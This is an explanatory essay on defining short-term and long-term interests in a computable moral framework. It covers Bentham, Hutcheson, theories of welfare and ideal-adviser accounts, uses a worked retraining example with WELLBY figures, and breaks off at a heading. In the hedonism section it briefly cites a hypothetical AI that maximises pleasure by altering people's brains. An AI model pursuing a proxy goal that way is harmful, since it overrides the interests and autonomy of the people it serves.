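# How to define and calculate a person's short-term and long-term interests in a computable moral framework

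## What a computer would need in order to work with "long-term interest"

In moral and practical advice, a person's interests are whatever makes that person's life go better for them. Parents, doctors, financial advisers and governments constantly appeal to interests, and they often contrast a person's short-term interests with their long-term ones. Since the eighteenth century a few philosophers, and later many economists, have tried to calculate these interests. Anyone who wants software to advise people on their interests has the same task, but must define the terms more precisely.

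Suppose someone tells a 30-year-old with a steady job that retraining is in their long-term interest. Most listeners would understand the advice, but a programmer could not turn it into a calculation because the speaker has not specified at least five things.

- Better in what respect? Retraining might raise the person's pay, use up their evenings and lead to more interesting work. If these pull in different directions, somebody has to say which of them counts, or how much of one makes up for a loss of another.
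- Compared with what? The alternative could be the present job, a different job, or the same course started five years later. Retraining may beat the first and lose to the last.
- Until when? A two-year course can look like a mistake over two years and a good decision over twenty. "Long-term" does not pick out a date.
- How likely? Some people drop out of courses, and some who finish find no work in the new field. The speaker might mean that retraining is sure to pay off, or only that the gamble is a good one.
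- By whose standard? The person's present wishes, their opinion at 50, the wishes they would have with full information and the adviser's idea of a good life can give four different answers.

### Two senses of "computable"

A definition of long-term interest is computable in principle if it gives a precise rule that leaves nothing to judgement, so that any two people or machines applying it to the same inputs get the same answer. It is computable in practice if someone can run that rule with the data and time they have.

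A computer can have a precise rule for calculating long-term interest and still lack the data to apply it. For example, the rule could be to add up how satisfied the person will be on each remaining day of their life under each option, then choose the option with the highest total. This rule is fairly precise once there is a scale for satisfaction, but nobody has daily satisfaction figures for the future.

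A rule is not right just because a computer can run it easily. A spreadsheet can instantly total a person's expected earnings up to retirement, but that total is a poor measure of their interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) explains, the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) saw that each extra sum of money adds less happiness the richer its owner already is, so the same sum brings different amounts of happiness to different people.

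### Hutcheson's formulas

Before Bentham, Hutcheson offered a "universal Canon to compute the Morality of any Actions" in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). His first formula was M = B × A, where M is the "moment", or quantity, of public good that a person produces, B is their benevolence and A is their abilities. A second formula was I = S × A, where I is the private good, or "interest", that a person produces for themselves and S is their self-love.

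Rearranging the first formula gives B = M ÷ A, which means that virtue (B) is the good someone does (M) divided by their power to do good (A). Hutcheson concluded that an honest shopkeeper can equal a prince in virtue, since a small amount of good divided by a small ability may be a large number.

He then corrected for mixed motives. If an action also serves the agent's own interest (I), self-love (S) has helped to produce the result, so M = (B + S) × A and therefore B = (M − I) ÷ A. If the action costs the agent something, the interest is added instead: B = (M + I) ÷ A. In the second case, I means all the advantage the agent could have had by not acting. This compares the action with a definite alternative, which partly answers the question "compared with what?". He also wanted probabilities computed on both sides when an action might provoke other people to do harm.

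Hutcheson's formulas would not help the 30-year-old much. They contain no dates, so they cannot distinguish a benefit next year from one in fifteen years. Hutcheson also gave no way to obtain a number for self-love or ability. And I = S × A explains how much good people secure for themselves, but to learn which of two options is better for someone, one would already have to know I for each option.

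A precise rule can still produce a result that nobody, including its inventor, would accept. Hutcheson conceded that applying mathematics to morals might look "extravagant and wild", and the editor of a modernised version of his *Ideas of virtue and moral good* notes that he dropped the equations from the final edition. The editor also points out that Hutcheson applied his correction for self-interest to evil actions as well as good ones, which implies that a murder done out of hatred is less bad if the murderer also stood to inherit. The editor guesses that Hutcheson mechanically copied the structure he had used for good actions without thinking about what it meant.

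### Bentham's circumstances

Bentham began with the word. A footnote in the *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* says that "interest", "not having any superior genus, cannot in the ordinary way be defined". One can define a triangle as a plane figure with three straight sides, because "plane figure" is a wider class to which triangles belong. Bentham thought that "interest" belonged to no such wider class. His remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was to replace talk of interests with talk of the pleasures and pains that particular people feel or expect. (Whether pleasure is the right thing to put in its place depends on one's theory of welfare.)

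The replacement does not settle whose standard to use. Bentham held that people are in general the best judges of their own interests, but he accepted that they can judge badly. A person's perceived interest can therefore differ from their "real" interest, which the encyclopedia defines as what the person would choose if fully rational and informed. On this account, a legislator has to know people's perceived interests to predict how they will respond to a law, and their real interests because the law is supposed to serve them. Someone who designs a program to advise on retraining is in much the same position.

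For the calculation, Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven "circumstances" that determine the value of a pleasure or pain.

| Circumstance | Meaning | Does it concern time? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | No |
| Duration | How long it lasts | Yes |
| Certainty or uncertainty | How likely it is to occur | No |
| Propinquity or remoteness | How soon it will come | Yes |
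| Fecundity | The chance that feelings of the same kind will follow | Yes, through what comes later |
| Purity | The chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow | Yes, through what comes later |
| Extent | How many people it reaches | No |

Bentham's procedure adds up the values of the pleasures that an act produces for one person, both at first and afterwards, and subtracts the values of the pains. It then repeats this for everyone else the act affects and combines the balances. Fecundity and purity need no separate entry, because they refer to the later pleasures and pains, which the sum already includes. If a student dislikes a course but enjoys the career that follows, the enjoyment is what Bentham called the "impurity" of the first pain.

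He used the word "profit" for distant pleasure, or whatever brings it about. This is the closest his chapter comes to long-term interest, and he did not say how far off a pleasure must be to count as distant.

The larger gap is that Bentham supplied no units. He told readers to sum "numbers" without saying where the numbers come from, and his own example shows the difficulty. The value of an estate in land, he observed, rises and falls with how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it, and how soon. These can be measured in years and odds. The valuation leaves out the intensity of the owner's pleasures from the land, because that depends on how each owner uses it.

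Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, reports that in a work of 1822 Bentham described intensity as "not susceptible of precise expression" but claimed that the other circumstances of a pleasure or pain were. One multiplies the duration of each pleasure or pain by its probability, then discounts the result for delay at the current rate of interest on money. The result is an amount of time, which Warke calls the "dose".

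An example of Warke's shows that the best choice depends on how intensely a person responds to each pleasure or discomfort, as well as on the doses. Two friends, Ben and Geri, can visit one of two photography exhibitions. The first offers 12 units of pleasure to the eye, 6 of the pleasure of friendship, and 8 of discomfort at irreligious pictures. The second offers 6, 6 and 0. With simple addition and subtraction, the second exhibition scores higher, by 12 to 10. But Ben and Geri respond with different intensities, which are represented by weights. With Ben's weights (0.3 for the eye, 1.2 for friendship, −0.5 for irreligion), the second exhibition scores higher, by 9 to 6.8. With Geri's weights (0.2, 0.8 and 0), the first scores higher, by 7.2 to 6. The best choice differs even though the durations and probabilities are the same for both friends. A program that advised a real person would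 need a way to find that person's weights, which Warke could make up for his example.

Scholars disagree about whether Bentham thought exact weights exist. Warke reads him as holding that different kinds of pleasure have no common unit, so some comparisons have no exact answer. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) cites manuscripts that point both ways. In one, Bentham wrote that money, unlike pleasure, divides into countable parts; in another, he wrote that pleasures relate to happiness as pence do to a pound. The article concludes that he knew how many errors could enter such calculations but thought that giving them up meant giving up on reason. On either reading, the method as he left it is not computable even in principle, because he gave no rule for turning an intensity into a number.

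Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgement or every law. He wanted people to keep it in view as a model, and he said that their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the model. This approach is sensible when a calculation takes too long. It works less well when the calculation has no units, because nobody can tell how close an estimate is to a total that has no defined size.

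### Definitions that a machine can execute

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants to give a machine the goal of promoting happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Using other abstract words only postpones the work, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of particular memory locations. A computer therefore could not use a definition of long-term interest such as "lasting fulfilment". It could use "the sum of the twenty numbers in this column", but the hard part would then be to show that those numbers measure what the adviser meant.

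The same problem arises with goals other than happiness. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of producing as many paperclips as possible. Someone must decide whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it snaps at the first use. Showing the machine a sample and asking for "things like this" still requires someone to say in which respects the things should be alike.

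Programmers could let a machine learn the definition instead of writing it themselves, but someone would still have to specify a standard for getting it right. Petersen notes that Bostrom's own proposals rely on this kind of learning. In the one Bostrom favours, the machine weights every possible goal by the probability that it is the right one, and acts on the average. Bostrom himself described the scheme as "wildly computationally intractable", so it fails in practice. Petersen adds that it also fails in principle, because nobody knows how to specify the standard that makes a goal "the right one". Present-day language models need such a standard too, even though they can produce fluent text about happiness, and advice on whether someone should retrain, without anyone having defined "happiness" or "should" for them. If two of their answers disagree, nobody can tell which is mistaken until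 someone has fixed the respect, the alternative, the period, the odds and the standard.

### Five terms and an invented case

Five terms make it possible to state these things briefly.

- *Welfare* (or well-being) is how well a person's life goes for that person.
- A *welfare path* is the sequence of a person's welfare levels, year by year, that would follow from an option.
- The *baseline* is the alternative option against which one counts a gain or a loss.
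- The *time horizon* is the last date whose effects a calculation includes.
- A *WELLBY* is one point on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year.

The training-course case puts them to use. It is invented, and no survey or experiment stands behind its figures. A 30-year-old can keep their present job or leave it for a two-year training course that leads to a different one. Their life satisfaction in each year, on the 0–10 scale, would be:

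| Option | Years 1–2 | Years 3–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the job | 6.0 in each year | 6.0 in each year |
| Take the course | 5.0 in each year | 6.3 in each year |

Each row is a welfare path. Keeping the job is the baseline, and the time horizon is the end of year 20, when the person turns 50. The course makes life worse at first and better later, so the answer can depend on where the calculation stops and on how much the later years count.

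The case also rests on assumptions about the remaining questions. It measures welfare by life satisfaction, using the person's own rating in each year. It treats it as certain that the person will finish the course and find the new job. It covers only this person, although the decision might also benefit or harm a partner or child, and it stops at age 50, when the person may have half their adult life ahead.

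## Decide what counts as good for a person

The training-course case measures welfare by the person's own ratings of their life, but a program could use a different measure. Suppose that in the first year of the course the person is bored most evenings, but is finally doing what they have wanted to do since school. They also learn a lot and lose touch with two close friends. The year is bad if welfare is pleasure, but it may be good if welfare is getting what one wants. If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, the year brings both a gain and a loss, and somebody has to decide which is larger.

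Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that anyone who proposes a theory must say which things make a life go well for the person living it, and why those things are good for that person. A hedonist and a desire theorist may agree that a pleasant evening is good for someone, but the hedonist thinks it is good because it is pleasant, and the desire theorist because the person wanted it. The difference matters to a programmer when someone has a pleasant evening that they did not want, because the two theories can then disagree about whether it was good for them.

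All three theories concern what is good in itself. Higher pay is good for most people because of what it leads to, so a program that counted both the pay and the enjoyment of a holiday bought with it would count the same benefit twice.

### Pleasure

According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. To apply it, a program would need a forecast of how pleasant or unpleasant each stretch of time would feel under each option. The programmer must also decide what "pleasant" means, since pleasures such as eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no obvious feeling in common. One could define a pleasure as any experience the person wants to continue, but that makes hedonism hard to distinguish from a desire theory.

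The best argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Hedonism also makes it easy to say when a benefit occurs, because a pleasure belongs to the time at which the person feels it. A program can therefore fill in a welfare path one year at a time, and nothing that happens in year 15 can change the entry for year 2.

If we judge lives by adding up their pleasures, a long enough life as an oyster is better than a rich human life. Suppose the human lives 80 years and gets 100 units of pleasure a year, while the oyster gets 0.01 units a year but can live as long as one likes. The human total is 8,000, and the oyster overtakes it after 800,000 years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of a higher quality, so that no amount of the lower kind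 outweighs them. A program could follow Mill by comparing options on higher pleasures first and using lower ones only to break ties, but it would then give up a lifetime's enjoyment of food for one more minute of Shakespeare. Critics add that if nobility makes a pleasure "higher", then something other than pleasantness makes it more valuable, and Mill's view is no longer hedonism.

The best-known objection to treating pleasure as the only good is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give a person whatever experiences they thought most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel. It would never break down, and the person would not know they were on it. A program that ranked options by pleasure would have to recommend plugging in for life. Nozick thought this would be a serious mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain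 way, and on the machine they would do neither. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives a similar example for powerful AI systems, in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure could alter people's brains so that they took the greatest possible pleasure in lying still on the ground.

Hedonists can reply that their theory explains why people recoil from the machine. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than those who become absorbed in novels and friendships because they believe these matter for their own sake. So people would be better off believing that real achievement matters, even if only pleasure did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the hedonist's strongest reply and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick run through the objection. But the reply shows only that the intuition against the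 machine could be mistaken. The 30-year-old faces a mild form of the same question, which is whether their welfare depends on the new job really helping anyone or only on whether it feels as if it does.

### Desire

In a desire theory, a person's life goes better when they get what they want and worse when they do not. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that in standard versions a desire counts as fulfilled if what the person wants happens, whether or not they feel any satisfaction. A program would therefore need data on what the person wants, how strongly they want it, and whether it happens.

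The main argument for desire theories is that a person's good must be connected to what that person could find attractive. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving them things they will never find appealing. Desire theorists can also answer the experience machine objection. A would-be novelist wants to write a novel, and the machine would only give them the experience of writing one. Economists had a practical reason to adopt the theory, since they could observe people's choices more easily than their pleasures.

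Most desire theorists count only desires for things wanted for their own sake, because satisfying other desires may not benefit the person. For example, someone who wants snow in the mountains only because they plan to ski gains nothing from the snow if they have to cancel the trip.

Uninformed desires are harder to exclude. Heathwood imagines a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual remedy is to count what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. Heathwood prefers to count his actual desires, including the later ones that eating the pie would frustrate. Suppose his desire for the pie has strength 3, and his desire that evening not to be ill will have strength 8. Eating the pie fulfils the first desire and frustrates the second, for a total of −5, while refusing it gives +5. With this method, the programmer must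 forecast what the man will want later, which is difficult, but doesn't have to work out what he would have wanted if he were better informed.

The programmer must also choose how to use a person's desires to evaluate their whole life. A *summative* theory adds up the fulfilled desires in a life, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. A *global* theory relies on the person's desires about how their life as a whole should go. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against summative theories by imagining that he offers to inject someone with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense desire for another dose every morning, and promises a free supply for life. Thousands of strong desires would be fulfilled, which would raise the summative total, yet few people would accept the offer. Under a global theory, the offer can count as bad for them, because most people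 do not want to live as addicts. But some people have no desires about their life as a whole, and others have badly informed ones. For example, a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may prefer to stay because he cannot imagine being a gardener.

Even a fully informed person may want something that isn't best for her. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. If she knows all her options and still wants this most, a desire theorist has to say that it is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept that. Others follow Aristotle, who thought that we want things because we believe they are good, and conclude that desire theorists are wrong to say that things are good for us because we want them.

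Another of Heathwood's cases leads to a contradiction, which is worse for a program than an implausible answer. Suppose someone who hates himself wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, his only desire is satisfied, so he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his only desire is unsatisfied, so he is badly off. A program that applied the rule literally would switch between the two answers forever.

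Desires are also awkward to date. Suppose a woman wants readers for her novel from the age of 30 until she dies at 60, and the book becomes famous ten years later. There are at least three ways to enter this in her welfare path:

- Enter the benefit when the event happens. The benefit then falls in a year when she no longer exists.
- Enter it in the years when she had the desire. Her welfare at 40 then depends on something that happens after her death, so nobody can complete the entry for that year until then.
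- Count a desire only if she still has it when it comes true. Her fame then brings her no benefit.

Heathwood reports defenders of the second and third rules, and notes that theorists disagree about whether the length of time someone holds a desire affects its value. A program needs an answer to that too, since a wish held for 30 years could count once or 30 times. (Desires that change over a life raise further problems.)

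### A list of goods

According to objective list theories, some things make a person's life better regardless of the person's attitude toward them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, proposes six: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. A program applying his list would need a measure of how much of each good the person would have under each option, and weights for combining the six measures.

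The list resembles what people say they want for those they love. They name things such as health, friendship and knowledge, without assuming that these are all one thing or that they matter only because the loved one wants them. A list can also explain why a life spent counting grass or in the experience machine seems poor, since both lack things on the list.

But why these six goods? *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* calls the whole category an "everything else bin". Reichlin answers with a test. A good belongs on the list if it meets five conditions:

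1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People can come to appreciate its benefit after overlooking it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Health meets the last condition most clearly, because healthy people seldom notice their health. Revenge fails the third condition, and pleasure may too. Reichlin leaves pleasure off his list.

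The test makes the list less arbitrary, because researchers could check several of the conditions by asking people. But it does not assign weights to the goods. Reichlin denies that they have a fixed ranking and allows different people to give them different priorities. This makes the theory more tolerant, but a program could not score the first year of the training course, with its gain in knowledge and loss of friendship, until someone decided how much knowledge makes up for a given loss of friendship.

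A second objection is that lists alienate people from their own good, by counting something as good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Reichlin replies that most reasonable people would come to value each of the goods once they had experienced it, as a shy person may come to value friendship after being persuaded to try it. He accepts that a few never would, but holds that the goods are still good for them. *Hybrid* theorists avoid that conclusion by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. A program based on a hybrid theory would therefore need data on whether a person has each good and on whether they enjoy or want it. Under either theory, rating solitude as bad for a hermit would not give a program a reason to interfere, because a theory of welfare does not settle when anyone may override another person's choices.

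Health and friendship last over time, so a programmer can enter them in a welfare path year by year. Achievement is harder to assign to particular years. Suppose finishing the training course is worth 3 points. The programmer could enter all 3 in year 2, when the person qualifies, enter 1.5 in each year of study, or add 3 to the life as a whole without assigning them to any year. Over 20 years, all three methods give the same total. Over the first year alone, the first method gives 0, the second gives 1.5, and the third gives no value.

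### When a desire for someone else's good counts

Self-interest includes other people's welfare only when it affects the person's own. Desire theorists find this boundary hard to draw because people want things for others. Suppose a parent wants to keep their career (strength 6) and wants their child to thrive (strength 9), but cannot have both. A program that counted every desire would score giving up the career at 9 − 6 = 3 and keeping it at 6 − 9 = −3, so it would count giving up the career as a gain for the parent, with no sacrifice.

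Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that self-sacrifice is logically impossible if a person's self-interest is whatever they most want to do, all things considered and with full information. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and worse for the agent than some alternative. But a voluntary act is the one the agent most wants to do, and if it is also informed, the theory counts it as the best act for the agent. In Overvold's example, a father wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, and his only real asset is a life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons get their education. The theory implies that he did what was best for himself.

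Several philosophers have tried to repair the theory by leaving some desires out. Overvold would count only desires for outcomes that cannot occur at a given time unless the person exists at that time. The parent's child can thrive without the parent, so that desire is excluded. Giving up the career now scores −6, which makes it a sacrifice, as most people would say it is. But the rule also excludes a football supporter's wish for the team to win, even if nothing matters more to the supporter that night. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found the rule counterintuitive. The result also depends on how a desire is worded, which is awkward for a program. For example, "my child thrives" fails the test, but "I see my child thrive" passes it.

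The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted only what people want for themselves, excluding their benevolent desires for others. That rule counts the supporter's desire, at least if the supporter wants the win for their own sake, but it implies that devoted parents don't benefit when their hopes for their children come true. Excluding moral desires in the same way would leave out what some people want most, which is justice.

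One could instead count only outcomes that the person knows about or experiences. This deals with another of Parfit's cases, in which he meets a seriously ill stranger, wants the stranger to recover, and never learns that they did. It also allows the supporter to benefit from the win. But it implies that someone whose spouse has a secret affair suffers no harm if they never find out and it changes nothing in their experience. It also doesn't help with the parent, who sees the child thriving every day.

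Heathwood also mentions counting only desires for things the person finds appealing, not things they merely tend to pursue. Under this rule, a parent who gladly gives up a career may gain a lot from it, while one who does so out of grim duty gains nothing. This excludes fewer real benefits than the other rules, but a program could not distinguish the two parents by their behaviour, because both make the same choice.

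An earlier paper, *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood, 2011), argues that the theory needs no exclusions if it is summative. A summative theory compares the father's two possible lives by adding up the desires that would be fulfilled in each and subtracting those that would not, regardless of which life he prefers when he decides. The long life would contain some guilt about his sons but could also contain decades of other fulfilled desires, so it can be better for him even though he knowingly rejects it. Similarly, suppose that over the next 20 years the parent would have a net 2 points of fulfilled desire a year at home and 3 a year in the career. The totals are 40 and 60, so the parent sacrifices 20 points by staying home. If the figures were reversed, staying home would not be a sacrifice.

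A comparison of two possible lives should count the desires the person would have in each. In Heathwood's example, Alice badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but chooses to help at a soup kitchen. The soup kitchen may not fulfil more of her desires than the disco would, because at the disco she would have acquired new ones, such as the desire to go on dancing with her partner. But if she would have spent the whole evening there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is unclear whether she gave anything up.

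Heathwood's solution suits a welfare path but leaves a problem. Overvold's objection works against theories based on which life a person prefers, and Parfit's drug example works against theories that add up desires within a life, so a desire theorist who switches forms to escape one problem runs into the other. Counting only desires for things the person finds truly appealing might rescue the summative form, since the addict does not find the drug appealing, but the program would then need data that choices cannot supply. It cannot use motives instead because, as Finlay (2008) points out in *Too Much Morality*, a self-interested motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for an act to be in one's interest.

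### Advice from a better-informed self

Another way to deal with mistaken desires is to let a better-informed version of the person decide. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to two intuitions: a person's good must be linked to what can motivate that person, and motives based on full information are better than motives based on error.

The simplest version, which equates a person's good with what they would want for themselves if fully informed, gives odd results. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed person would already know and would not want to look it up. A person who has never learned to like caviar gains nothing from a plate of it, even if they would love it after the right training.

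The philosopher Peter Railton therefore made the informed self an adviser. His account of 1986 takes the following steps:

1. Start with the actual person, with their present tastes and circumstances.
2. Imagine the same person with full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and with no errors of reasoning.
3. Ask what this adviser would want the actual person to want, given the actual person's position.
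4. The answer is what is good for the actual person.

In the training-course case, the adviser knows what the new job is like and whether the 30-year-old would finish the course. The adviser doesn't need to go to an open day at the college, but might well want the 30-year-old to go to one.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful machine. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition* and described it, in part, as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" (quoted in Muehlhauser and Helm). It concerns humanity as a whole, but working it out might require doing the same for each individual. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong forum post by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, calls the individual version "Personal CEV". Railton was defining a person's good, whereas Personal CEV is a method a machine could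 use to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is good for someone.

A comment under the post, apparently by Yudkowsky, describes how it might work. The machine observes a person and builds a model that predicts their choices. It separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The model first predicts, correctly, that he will drink it. After his belief about the glass is corrected, the model predicts that he would choose water instead.

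The comment compares this with chess. Telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, but it can apply a rule that defines a winning position. With unlimited computing power, it could then play perfectly. Extrapolated volition is meant to be computable in principle in the same way, but nobody yet has a precise rule for separating values from beliefs in a model of a real person. Muehlhauser and Helm also ask which method of extrapolation to use, how far people's values would converge, and whether a computer could finish the calculation.

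#### Can there be a fully informed self?

The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal-adviser theories in 1994, and three of them concern whether a suitable adviser could exist. First, a person's outlook changes, so their ideal version at 30 may disagree with their ideal version at 50. Second, a person may have to live some lives to judge them, and living one life can prevent them from judging the next without bias. Having the adviser forget each life after living it and recover all the memories at the end might not solve this, because remembering a life after many others may be quite unlike living it. Third, the process might drive the adviser mad.

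Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the same ideal, which she calls a "birds-eye point of view" on one's possible lives. A person might need a monk's patience and faith to know fully what it is like to be a contented monk, but neither trait to know what it is like to be a contented gambler. One person may not be able to have both kinds of knowledge at once.

Crazy88 and Muehlhauser reply with a "parliament", an idea from Bostrom. A computer simulates many informed versions of the person, from different starting ages and along different paths, and these versions vote and trade. No version has to live several lives, so the second and third objections no longer apply, and the voting turns many voices into one decision. But someone must still decide which versions get seats, and no member has experienced every life. One commenter under the post asks why a vote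 should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people.

A more modest reply is that the adviser does not need to rank every pair of lives. A comment under *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's argument, compares a day with a good book to a day of beatings by angry baboons. A person can know which is better without living through both. On this view, a program could rank the easy pairs and report that it has no answer for the rest. That is less than Railton's definition was meant to cover, but it may be enough for much ordinary advice.

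#### Would the adviser want what is good for the person?

Sobel's fourth objection is that the adviser, accustomed to perfect knowledge, might think the actual person's life so limited that death would be better. According to the comment attributed to Yudkowsky, the adviser would see the ordinary life as a terrible loss because people are known to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. This reaction should disappear if the machine made the adviser compare outcomes directly and showed it accurately how the actual person experiences life.

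That reply does not deal with an adviser who despises the person. Heathwood points out that solving this by requiring the adviser to be benevolent looks circular, because a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the person, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

Rosati has a related worry, arguing in part that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article. Full information could change someone so much that the resulting adviser no longer cares about the same things as the actual person. Railton's third step reduces this danger because the adviser chooses for the actual person, but it does not guarantee that the actual person could ever care about the advice. A programmer could add that requirement as a separate check, but the program would then have to predict what the person is able to care about.

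### Choosing between the theories

A program can sometimes compare options without choosing a theory. If the 30-year-old's new job would be more enjoyable, closer to what they want and richer in every listed good, it makes years 3 to 20 better under every theory, and the theories can differ only about the two years of study. When they differ about the option as a whole, someone has to decide which failure in this table is most acceptable.

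| Theory | Required data | Treatment of time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant or painful each period would feel | Each pleasure counts when the person feels it | Recommends the experience machine |
| Desire theory, summative | Every desire in each possible life, its strength, and whether it comes true | Needs a rule for desires that come true later or after death | Recommends Parfit's drug |
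| Desire theory, global | The person's preferences between whole lives | Judges whole lives, so gives no yearly figures | Makes informed self-sacrifice impossible |
| Objective list | Amounts of each good, and weights | Health and friendship count while they last; achievement needs a rule | Supplies no weights, and may call things good that the person will never value |
| Ideal adviser | What a fully informed version of the person would want for them | Depends on the age of the version that gives the advice | The adviser may not exist, or may not care about the same things |

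## Define self-interest, short-term interest and long-term interest

A theory of welfare settles what goes into each year of a welfare path. To work out which of two options is in someone's interest, a program also needs a rule for comparing the paths. One formula covers all the everyday terms. A person's interest in option a over option b, from year s to year e, is

E[ Σ w(t) × (u(a,t) − u(b,t)) ], with t running from s to e.

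- *u(a,t)* is the person's welfare in year t if they choose option a. Here it is their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, taken for granted for now.
- *u(b,t)* is their welfare in the same year under the baseline, option b.
- *w(t)* is the weight of year t. If every weight is 1, a point of welfare counts the same whenever it comes. How to choose the weights is a separate question.
- *Σ* means that one adds up the weighted differences for all the years from s to e.
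- *E* stands for expected value: work out the sum for each way things might turn out, multiply it by the probability of that outcome, and add the results.

Only the person's own welfare appears in the formula, so it measures self-interest.

In the training-course case, the outcome is certain and every weight is 1, so the calculation needs only subtraction and addition. The course brings 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0 in each of the first two years and 6.3 − 6.0 = +0.3 in each of the next 18.

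### From the formula to the everyday terms

Each everyday term fixes s, e and w. With equal weights and a short run of two years, the course compares with the job as follows:

| Term | Years counted | Course over job, in WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate interest | 1 | −1.0 |
| Short-term interest | 1–2 | −2.0 |
| Long-term interest, later years only | 3–20 | +5.4 |
| Long-term interest, whole horizon | 1–20 | +3.4 |
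| Self-interest | 1 to the end of life | +3.4, if the paths are equal after year 20 |

The condition in the last row matters. If the new job damaged the person's back and lowered their life satisfaction by 0.2 points in each of years 21 to 40, they would lose another 4.0 WELLBYs. The course would then be against their self-interest by 0.6 WELLBYs, although the 20-year figure would still be +3.4.

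"Long-term interest" has two rows because people use the phrase in two ways. It can mean only the later years, as in "short-term pain for long-term gain", or the whole period, including the pain, as "do what is best for you in the long term" usually does. The whole-horizon reading is closer to what philosophers call the self-interest theory, which a review in The New York Review of Books describes as always acting to get the best results for oneself over one's entire life.

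The two readings of "long-term interest" can give opposite answers. Suppose the course were so gruelling that life satisfaction fell to 3.0 for two years. The short-term figure would be −6.0 and the later years would still bring +5.4, for a total of −0.6. The course would then be in the person's long-term interest if the term covers only the later years, but not if it covers the whole horizon. A program should therefore show which years each figure covers. It should also never add the short-term figure to the whole-horizon figure. In the original example, that sum would be −2.0 + 3.4 = +1.4, which counts the first two years twice.

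A running total is often more useful than any single figure. For the original course, it reaches −2.0 at the end of year 2, then rises by 0.3 a year, reaching −0.2 after year 8 and turning positive in year 9. Anyone who expects to leave the new career within eight years can see that the 20-year figure does not apply to them.

### When short-term and long-term interests conflict

A person's short-term and long-term interests conflict over two options when the short-term and long-term figures have opposite signs. Under the later-years reading, a conflict means only that the choice involves a trade-off, whereas under the whole-horizon reading it means someone who looked only at the short run would choose the worse option. The gruelling course involves a trade-off (−6.0 in the short term against +5.4 in the later years), but a short-sighted person would be right to turn it down, because the whole-horizon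 figure is also negative.

The philosopher Matthew Hanser used a difference of this kind to object to defining harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man* loses the use of his legs in an accident and gets better, bionic ones. His life as a whole goes better because of the accident, so comparing whole lives seems to miss the harm it did him at first. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, replies that an economic policy can raise output this year and lower it next year without contradiction, and that we can be interested in either short-term or long-term well-being. This removes the paradox but does not settle which figure to act on. For a decision about one's own life, the whole-horizon figure is the better one to use because it includes everything the short-term figure does.

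Whether short-term and long-term interests conflict also depends on where the short run ends. With the original course, they conflict if the short run lasts from one to eight years. If it lasts ten, the short-term figure is already +0.4 and there is no conflict, though nothing in the person's life is different. A sharp cut-off also excludes harms that fall just after it from the short-term figure. If the short run ends after year 2, a bad month in December of that year counts as short-term, but the same month in January of year 3 does not.

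Decreasing weights can replace the sharp cut-off. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the 20-year total for the course is roughly −1.0 − 0.5 + 0.15 = −1.35. This is also a short-term figure, but the later years still have some influence on it.

### Compared with what?

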